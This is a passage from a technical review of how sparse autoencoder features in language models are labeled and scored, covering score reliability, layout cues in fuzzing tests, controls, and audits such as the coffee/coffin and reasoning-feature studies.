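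Suppose the word contributes a value of 1 along its direction, and the reasoning contributes the same total energy (the sum of squared values) spread evenly over 100 other directions, each with a typical value of 0.1. A sparsity penalty of 0.5 per unit of activation shrinks every value by 0.25 and sets those smaller than 0.25 to zero. The word's value falls to 0.75, which leaves 56% of its energy. On average, only about one of the 100 reasoning values remains above zero, and the reasoning retains 0.24% of its total energy.

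This calculation assumes that the dictionary already contains all the right directions, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty. The study proves a similar result for TopK, which keeps too few values to include all the small ones. Real training is more complicated, so the study presents the theory as motivation for its experiments. Still, the theory implies that finding a feature for "wait" but none for reconsidering a step is weak evidence that the model represents only the word.

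## Does a high score show that a label is right?

A correct label usually scores well in simulation, detection or fuzzing, but scores can be high because the features are simple or the test items give away the answer. A feature's score can also change a lot with a new sample of examples.

### Labels for untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries whose own weights were partly random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

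- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same randomized model, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears, instead of the token's embedding

Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 random features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. At 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained model and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Results were similar in a subset of the tests that used dictionaries trained on ten times as much text.

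A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it still gives each token a consistent vector. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of equally few transformed directions, which a dictionary can find. The control removes this consistency, which leaves little to label. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but didn't settle which effect matters more.

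The features themselves differed between the trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues measured the token entropy of each feature's top examples, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, and features that fired on many different tokens usually scored poorly. Some features of the trained models fired on many tokens and still scored well, as one would expect of features for abstract concepts.

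One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "papers", including abrasive papers and a driver's papers. Its label named the word, so it was at least partly right. Another feature, from a randomized version, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something. The study shows that a high average score is poor evidence that the model learned the concepts in the labels, but it doesn't show that well-scoring labels are usually false.

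Scores do separate trained networks from random ones in some cases. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found that small randomized models, such as those with 70 million parameters, scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as the models grew. The dictionaries also grew, from about 33,000 features to 262,000, while the vocabulary stayed at about 50,000 tokens, so the largest dictionary could hold a feature for every token. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because a dictionary with only about 4,000 features for the 1-billion-parameter model had similar label scores to the full-sized one.

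### Answers in the layout of the test

The layout of fuzzing items often reveals the correct answer, as Chen found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026). Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Each run has 20 active windows, where the feature fires, and five inactive ones. The windows are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active ones the feature fires most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive windows) of 0.979. Guessing would score 0.5, and the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.

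Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code produced them. In that version, the marks in inactive windows fall at the same positions each time because the random seed is fixed, and those positions are almost never in the middle. If the positions were random, about one in five inactive windows would have a mark in the middle, since they have 3.6 marks on average. The rule's score would fall to 0.880, and the rule would beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

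A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. In active windows, the code marks tokens that reach at least 30% of the window's highest value, which gives 1.9 marks on average. In inactive windows, the number of marks is the average count of all active tokens per active window, rounded up. The number of marks is therefore usually enough to identify the kind of window.

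| Test items | Answer "yes" if | Rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | the number of marks differs from that in inactive windows | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | the number of marks differs from that in inactive windows | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current Delphi code, GPT-2 Small | the 25th of 32 tokens has no mark | 0.978 | – |

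The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 features. Its windows are 127 tokens long and not centered on the peak, so the middle-token rule scores just 0.552. But the number of marks still reveals the answer, so removing one cue can leave another in place.

Chen also derives the best score that any rule using only the marks could reach:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\mathrm{TV}) .$$

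TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns in active and inactive windows. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no pattern occurs in both kinds of window. Copying each inactive window's marks from a randomly chosen active window would make TV 0, so no rule that uses only the marks could beat chance. Chen has not yet built or tested a set of items like this.

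### Did the scorers use the cue?

A simple rule can do well even if the language models didn't use it. On 50 of the features, Chen looked at the few windows where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three scorers had 11 active windows with no mark in the middle, and they accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. All three rejected the five inactive windows with a mark in the middle. These results give little sign that the scorers relied on the middle mark, though 16 windows per scorer are too few to rule it out. Scorers did somewhat better on features where the mark-count rule also did better (rank correlation about 0.3), so they may have used the number of marks.

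Chen then built simulation tests without the position cue for 49 of the features. Each test had about five 64-token windows with a firing at a random position, and five random windows. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received the feature's own label, and 0.013 when it received another feature's label. Always predicting a firing at the same position scored 0.015 at best. Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher with the features' own labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

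This is good evidence that labels carry real information. But on Neuronpedia's centered windows, Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features, while a rule that always predicted a firing in the middle scored 0.720. The two sets of windows also differ in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so this positional cue may explain only part of Jev's drop from 0.478 to 0.331. The ranking of the features changed less than the scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets. Chen concludes that the study did not show that the cue distorts rankings, though this does not rule out distortion.

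Training a scorer on centered windows is riskier. A small model that Chen trained on them scored 0.526 on new features with their labels, and the same model trained without labels scored 0.438. The model had apparently learned mostly where firings tend to occur and how they tend to look.

OpenAI's older simulation data has a different weakness. It lists each neuron's five strongest passages first, so a rule can predict activity in those five and none in the others. On 400 neurons, this rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used this cue, but the comparison shows that a correlation computed over all tokens at once can be fairly high without any information about which tokens activate the neuron. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the correlation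 within passages.

### How repeatable is a score?

A label can score well in one test and badly in another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this for dictionaries of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They changed one part of the labeling process at a time, using four corpora, five random draws of examples, two explainers and three rewordings of each label. Each of these draws took ten of the feature's 100 strongest passages.

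Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a test called purity, which measures whether passages that express the label activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't. For each test, they calculated a reliability coefficient, the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

The first variance measures how much typical scores differ between features, and the second measures how much repeated scores of the same feature differ. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the coefficient is 0.75, which is good by the study's standard. A coefficient of 0 means that a feature's score in one draw doesn't help predict its score in the next. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

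| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

An estimated ratio of variances can be negative, even though the true ratio can't, because the calculation subtracts the variation that noise alone would produce. The 95% interval for simulation across draws on Pythia is −0.07 to 0.04, so the result is indistinguishable from zero reliability.

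Simulation scores can vary widely even when the label barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in simulation scores to the test passages. Checking that two draws produce similar labels therefore doesn't replace scoring both.

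The low simulation coefficient partly reflects a shift that affected all the features together. The average score over about 240 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Luck that affected each feature separately would nearly cancel out in such an average, so something common to the whole draw must have changed. This kind of shift lowers the coefficient even where the ranking stays the same. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing it would raise the coefficient to about 0.12, which is still poor. With the published prompt, the scorer also gives one number per text rather than per token, so this may not be quite the same test that Bills and colleagues used.

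The mean detection score is more stable. On Pythia, it stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, even though individual features' scores were unreliable. Each feature's score depends on only ten active and ten inactive passages, so one different answer changes it by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features. The test can therefore be adequate for estimating a dictionary's average even when it is nearly useless for choosing the best features. Paulo and colleagues found that broader sampling raised the median detection score by 0.02, which is about the size of the range between these draws.

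The fuzzing results may not apply to other pipelines. Scores on Pythia averaged only 0.53–0.57, too close to chance to rank features reliably, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported medians of 0.73–0.77 on Gemma 2 9B.

### Do scores distinguish between dictionary designs?

Researchers often use average label scores to argue that one kind of autoencoder is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from the labeling and testing process. For simulation on Pythia, draws accounted for 50% of the variation, corpora for 38%, explainers for 5%, wording for 4% and design for 2%. Design's largest share was 15%, in detection on Apertus, where corpora accounted for 46%. These percentages come from the paper's appendix. Some differ from those in the main text, but design has a small share in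 both.

The comparison covers just three designs, and more varied ones might differ more. Changes in score between corpora may also reflect a real property of the feature, since one that fires on legal prose should score differently on computer code. But this doesn't easily explain the differences between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

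If two papers report different average scores for two dictionaries, the difference may come from their corpora or draws. A fair comparison uses the same passages and explainer for both dictionaries and includes more than one draw.

### Averages that hide busy features

Average scores usually give every feature equal weight. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this can be misleading, because some features fire far more often than others. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing rate,

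$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i} ,$$

where *rᵢ* is the firing rate of feature *i* and *sᵢ* is its label's score.

Suppose a dictionary has two features. One fires on 2% of tokens, and its label scores 0.55. The other fires on 0.02% of tokens, and its label scores 0.95. The ordinary average is 0.75, but the weighted average is

$$\frac{2\times 0.55+0.02\times 0.95}{2+0.02}\approx 0.55 .$$

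The feature with the poor label produces 100 of every 101 firings. Adding 98 more features like the second one raises the ordinary average to 0.95 but the weighted average only to 0.75, because the poorly labeled feature still accounts for half of all firings.

Smith and colleagues imagine an extreme version of this, a dictionary in which most features detect specific pairs of tokens and a small remainder reconstructs everything else. Its ordinary average score would be excellent, even though nobody could interpret the few features that do most of the reconstruction.

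The effect appeared in dictionaries with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted ones generally fell as the dictionaries used more features per token. Features that fired more often tended to have worse labels. Adding a penalty on frequent firing removed most features that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and tended to improve the weighted average. The team is unsure whether this is real progress, because the penalty might only split one obscure feature into several that fire less often.

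A weighted average would also barely reflect the score of a feature for a rare but dangerous request, so users who care about such features still need to see their individual scores.

### When explainers disagree

Another check is to have several explainers label the same feature. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. The tool shows labels from a Llama, a GPT and a Gemini model, each with fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. They note that explainers often give contradictory labels for the same feature, and that different tests can give conflicting scores for the same label.

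The tool splits each label into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. A phrase counts fully if all three explainers gave it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. If the labels were "ferries and islands", "ferries and timetables" and "ferries and tourism", the explainers would share one of their two phrases, so their agreement would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Disagreement between labels is a useful reason to look at a feature, but it can have several causes. The feature may have no clear pattern, or an explainer may have missed a spelling or topic that the examples share. The explainers may also have received different evidence. In DECODE, the Llama model received examples from the whole activation range, while the other two labels came from Neuronpedia, which used different inputs.

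Agreement among explainers is weaker evidence than it looks because language models can share the same biases, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of a unit that fires on every "bank", three explainers shown only financial examples would probably all write "financial institutions". The tool therefore has a person label a small set of features by hand, and a classifier extends those judgments to the rest.

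It also compares pairs of features, such as two that both fire on tokens starting with "sta". The label "tokens starting with 'sta'" might score well for both features, but neither score would show that the dictionary had split the pattern arbitrarily between them.

### Scoring without a label

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) removes the label from the test to separate these two causes. The evaluator sees five passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

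Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and were right 64% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The features that were harder for them were generally harder for Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Most features were somewhat harder for Claude than for the humans, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see.

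The intruder also has marks on random tokens, as many as the activating passages have on average, rounded down. This reduces the mark-count cue that Chen found but may not eliminate it, since the counts in the activating passages can vary while the intruder's is always near their average.

Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of a feature's firings than on the weakest, but remained well above chance throughout. Weak firings therefore often have a recognizable pattern, even when a short label describes them poorly.

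The test can miss that a feature has several meanings, because all four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation range. In the earlier mixture example, about 82% of the strongest tenth is concept A and nearly all of the weakest eight tenths is concept B. The four passages would usually share a concept, so the unit would score well even though it responds to two.

A variation of the intruder test can show whether a feature's strong and weak activations look different. All five passages activate the feature, but four come from one part of its activation range and the intruder comes from another. When the four came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When the four came from weaker activations, it did no better than chance. Strong and weak activations often look different,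 but the test doesn't show whether the weak ones come from a second concept or are just noisier.

A good result in either version shows that the examples have something in common. It doesn't show that a particular label describes what they share, so users who want to rely on the label still have to test it.

### Controls for a label score

Four controls address the problems described above.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
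|---|---|---|
| Label-free rule | Predict the answers from mark positions, mark counts and passage order | The rule does as well as the scorer |
| Shuffled label | Give the scorer another feature's label | The score hardly falls |
| Untrained network | Train and label a dictionary on the same model with random weights | The scores are similar |
| Repeated draws | Choose new examples and test passages several times | The features' ranking changes |

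The first two tests take little effort and apply to individual labels. They work best together, since a scorer could beat a simple rule by using a cue other than the label, and a comparison with a shuffled label would reveal this. But even a label that is too narrow can easily beat a shuffled one. If a feature responds to all boats, "ferries" will do better than "tax law", so passing the shuffled-label test shows only that the label is relevant.

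The untrained network is a control for the whole dictionary. If the trained network's labels score no better on average than the untrained network's, they may still be correct, but their average score isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. Comparing token entropy as well can show whether the trained network's features respond to more than single words.

The number of draws needed depends on how reliable one draw is. If a single draw has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* draws:

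$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho} .$$

Detection on Pythia had a ρ of 0.18, so researchers would need to average five draws to reach 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend, and 14 to reach 0.75. Fuzzing had a ρ of 0.35 and would need two draws to reach 0.5 and six to reach 0.75. For simulation, the estimate of ρ was about zero, so averaging more draws would not help until researchers had found and fixed whatever made the scores shift.

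## How many published labels survive a direct test?

Published pass rates range from zero to over 90% because researchers have tested different kinds of units against very different standards. The first large test, in 2023, covered some of the best-scoring labels then available.

### GPT-4's best labels for GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which are the top 0.6%. For each neuron they built two sets of sentences:

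1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of them.
2. The team searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the label. If the label is right, they all should.

Any value above zero counted as firing. The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

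On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (sensitivity), and 50% of the strings on which they fired fit the label (precision). The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the team tested neurons against other neurons' labels. The labels are therefore informative, but they are a poor guide to when a neuron fires.

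The 50% figure depends on how many sentences of each kind the test includes, so it does not estimate precision on ordinary text. The test also counts every activation above zero, including the weakest, which fit labels least well. A higher threshold would probably have improved precision, as it did for the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues.

F1 barely correlated with the simulation score (−0.1). All 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. But Huang and colleagues explain how a label that is half wrong can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5%. In the other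 99.5% of tests, the mistake doesn't lower the score.

Some of the wrong labels were close to a better one. A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "major" as to "negligible" and "minor". The team inspected 100 labels that failed to cover some of their neurons' firings and found that at least six of the neurons fired on opposites of the labeled concept. Most of the uncovered firings, however, were on unrelated but coherent concepts, as expected of polysemantic neurons. Labels about spelling or other aspects of form had a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 62% for the rest.

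Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. In their illustration, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tests covered six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each. In most tasks, though not those on numbers, swapping the values of the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept worked about as often as swapping the values of random neurons. Swaps worked far more often with neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test sentences than with either of those groups.

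This is a harder test than the labels were meant to pass, because a neuron can detect dates accurately and still have little effect by itself. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron produced the expected change. Individual dictionary features can have clearer effects, at least when their directions match particular tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that in 88–100% of pairs, deleting such a feature changed its token's logit more than deleting a control feature did.

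### A random sample from Neuronpedia

*SAEVerbalizer* needed reliable labels to train its own labeling model, so it first inspected 200 random features from Neuronpedia by hand. The features came from a dictionary of about 262,000 for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B.

For 155 of the 200 features, the strongest examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the 45 that did have one, the team judged Neuronpedia's label accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label (95% Wilson interval 8–17%). Among the features with a clear pattern, 51% had an accurate label (interval 37–65%).

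The result is striking because the standard was low. A label only had to describe the kind of evidence that produced it, and the team did not test whether the feature fired on new text. Some of the 23 accurate labels might well have failed the test that Huang and colleagues used. On the other hand, when a feature mainly promotes a particular next token, as the "say 8" feature does, its strongest examples can look unrelated until the reader checks what follows them. The paper gives few details of how the team judged coherence, and stricter or more lenient readers might have reached quite different numbers.

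The size of the training sets provides a rough check. The team used a language model to filter all the candidate labels, and kept those that were specific, described a consistent pattern and matched at least 87.5% of the examples. At layer 31, enough labels passed to fill a training set of 12,000 and three test sets totaling 2,200, but not a training set of 24,000. Assuming that nearly every feature had a label, between 5% and 10% of the dictionary passed, which is close to the result of the manual inspection. At layer 16 of the same model, however, at least 19% passed, so the pass rate at one layer is a poor guide to the rate at others, even within the same model.

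Karne checked labels for the same model by hand and got a better result, but the way Karne selected features would have excluded most features without a clear pattern.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet with public tools. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers, and labels from Neuronpedia.

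Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff" in any word, so it fires on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Given the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a coffin. When the feature was suppressed, the model used words such as "casket" instead. Both the activations and this change in output fit the spelling better than the label.

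A feature labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" had the same problem. It fired on "morsel" and "morals", and suppressing or amplifying it affected words containing "mor" in general. "Coffee" is presumably much more common than "coffin" in most text, so the first feature's top examples would seldom include "coffin". This resembles the earlier unit that fires on every "bank" but gets a label about finance, except that "coffee" and "coffin" are different words that share some letters.

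Other labels failed when the context changed. A feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired just as readily on the exposure setting of a camera. Another, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fired mainly after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but did not fire on "coffee" alone. A third, labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", is active on 96.7% of all tokens, so the share of its firings that concern climate change can be at most slightly higher than the share of such tokens in the corpus.

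Labels that get the topic right may still not distinguish between features on that topic. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature whose label the terms were meant to fit responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Random matching would get one of the five right on average, so two is weak evidence that the differences in the labels' wording reflect differences between the features. The team also chose the terms itself and used only ten per label.

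### Labels that held up

Ronge and colleagues also found good labels, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" for feature 9463 in layer 18. The feature fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The team wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the feature's activation rose with each level. It missed some specialist terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". Amplifying the feature changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a cocktail to coffee.

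Three of the other successful labels were "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", "references to lists and list-making processes", and a label for the phrase "would have" and similar expressions. The features with these labels fired on the expected text and changed the model's output in the expected direction. The first two labels describe a mood and a kind of document, so labels for something broader than a single word can also succeed.

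The team picked all these cases, good and bad, by hand, and the tests were small. They show that both outcomes occur, but not how often.

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature is one of the best-tested successes. Arabic script is over 600 times as common among the tokens that activate the feature as in the data overall, even though the feature misses some Arabic script and fires weakly on some other text, as described earlier. Few other labels are as easy to check with a program.

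### Features for reasoning

Labels that name a mental process are harder to check. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested the idea that certain features represent reasoning. This is the reasoning-feature study from earlier sections, which has also appeared under the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

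Several earlier papers identified "reasoning features" by comparing how strongly features fire on step-by-step reasoning and on other text. Ma and colleagues chose their candidates the same way, so an explainer did not write these labels from top activations. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest value in each text. They ranked the features, usually by Cohen's *d* (the difference between the two averages, divided by the pooled standard deviation), and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations, which varied the layer and covered six models, two reasoning datasets and three ranking methods. In one configuration, only 78 features met the minimum requirements.

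The first test checks whether inserting a few tokens into ordinary text is enough to activate a feature. For each candidate feature, the team found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts and compared them with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words, and used the result from the one with the strongest effect.

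In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates responded, and in the other eight the range was 43–96%. These figures include small effects, because a *d* of 0.2 was enough to count. The totals for the main configurations are as follows.

| Effect of the injected tokens | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5–0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2–0.5) | 255 | 18% |
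| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

If activations followed normal distributions, a *d* of 0.8 would mean that a text with injected tokens activates the feature more than an unaltered text 71% of the time. A *d* of 0.2 would mean 56%. It seems reasonable to say that injected tokens "drive" a feature in the first row, but not in the third.

Counting only the strongest of eight injections adds little bias here. With 500 texts in each group, chance would produce a *d* of 0.2 or more in fewer than 1% of features, even with eight independent attempts per feature.

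A bigger weakness is that the baseline was unaltered text rather than text with random tokens inserted. Any insertion disrupts a passage and adds tokens on which the feature could reach a high value. In the one configuration with a published breakdown, putting the tokens at the start of the text had the strongest effect for about 70% of features. Models often process the first few positions unusually, as the massive activations described earlier show, so part of the effect may not depend on which tokens the team inserted. Inserting random tokens in the same positions would have measured that part.

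In the same configuration, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. The paper describes the last two as equal. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only 36% of the gap in medians between ordinary and reasoning text.

The second test looked for counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration, 248 in total in the main experiments. Gemini 3 Pro read the reasoning examples that activated a feature most strongly and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote five non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and five paraphrases of the strongest examples meant not to activate it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it reached more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that activation.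 The process stopped when there were three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on explanations such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps" and on advice to hikers that they "first need to navigate the steep ridge". Another fired on text about handling things "separately" or "individually", whether in a multiplication problem or in instructions for packing china.

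Gemini classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. None of the 126 features tested in the other eight configurations passed either.

### How strict was the reasoning test?

A feature counted as genuine only if it fired reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, ignored phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and kept firing when the same reasoning was reworded. Few features of any kind would pass. Suppose a feature handles 90% of the adversarial texts correctly, which most people would probably consider good. Over ten rounds it would face up to 50 texts of each kind, and about 79% of the time it would produce at least three counterexamples of each kind.

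The actual features seem to have failed by a wider margin. Among the 153 features with published round counts, 75% of the searches ended within two rounds. A feature that handled 90% of the texts correctly would fail within two rounds only about 0.5% of the time.

The paraphrases are more open to question, because they were supposed to preserve the reasoning but some read more like summaries. In one original, the writer "first needed to consider the current state of AI research", but the paraphrase was only a statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A reasoning feature should not activate on a paraphrase that contains no reasoning. People who did not know the activations could have judged whether each paraphrase still contained reasoning, much as annotators did in the sensitivity study below.

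The team also amplified three top candidates to see whether the model would reason better, but accuracy did not improve for any of them. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but amplifying one feature cut the score on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give 25% on these four-option multiple-choice questions, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general. This result is therefore little evidence about what the features represent.

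The paper's mathematical argument, described earlier, gives a reason to expect such failures. A sparsity penalty keeps a recurring cue such as "wait" but removes most of the more varied reasoning around it. The share of the reasoning that is kept shrinks exponentially as the reasoning varies over more directions. The corresponding bound for a TopK autoencoder falls more slowly. If the autoencoder keeps ten values and the reasoning is spread over 1,000 directions, it retains at most 17% of the reasoning's energy on average.

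The theorem can't establish that this is why the 248 features failed, but it suggests that searching for one feature per process may be the wrong approach, since the information could be spread over many features. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out this possibility, or features that respond partly to wording and partly to reasoning. Their results are strong evidence against the narrower claim that a large difference in activation between reasoning and ordinary text is enough to identify a reasoning feature.

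### Features that miss similar text

In the sensitivity study from the first section, Tian and colleagues tested each feature on imitations of passages that activate it. They didn't use labels, so a badly worded label can't explain a failure. Of the 1,347 high-scoring features, 82 fired on at most half of their ten imitations, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

These features came from a dictionary of a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The team sampled 10,000 and kept the 2,061 that activated on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of those passages after the team shortened them to about 20 tokens. The 90% requirement excludes features that need a long context. In a dictionary of 65,000 features for the same model, the same requirements removed 51% instead of 79%.

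With only ten texts per feature, chance affects the number of features that fired on five or fewer. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer of their texts, but fewer than one would be expected to fire on two or fewer. Chance therefore can't explain the 23 features that did. The texts for each feature also came from a single request, so they may share a quirk that keeps the feature from firing on any of them.

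The human check addresses that concern. Annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The set included 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating passages and 16 texts written for a different feature. The annotators rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. They also rated all 16 texts for other features as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't accepting every text as a match.

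In a preliminary finding, Tian and colleagues report that a model given both the examples and a feature's automated label wrote texts that were less likely to activate the feature than a model given the examples alone. After looking at samples, they think this happened because labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Audit | What the team tested | Choice of units | Standard | Result |
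|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | 300 at random from those scoring at least 0.8 | Neuron fires on all and only the strings that fit | 64% sensitivity, 50% precision |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | Neuronpedia labels, Gemma 3 27B | 200 at random from one layer | Top examples share a pattern and the label describes it | 23 of 200 passed |
| Ronge and colleagues | Neuronpedia labels, Llama 3.1 8B | By hand | Firings and effect on output match the label | Passes and failures, no rate |
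| Ma and colleagues, injection | "Reasoning" features, main configurations | Top 100 by difference in activation | Injected tokens have a negligible effect | 10–55% passed |
| Ma and colleagues, counterexamples | The same | Up to 20 per configuration that passed injection | Gemini judges the feature genuine | 0 of 248 passed |
| Tian and colleagues | Features without their labels, Gemma 2 2B | 1,347 scoring at least 0.9, after filtering | Feature fires on more than half of ten similar texts | 1,265 of 1,347 passed |

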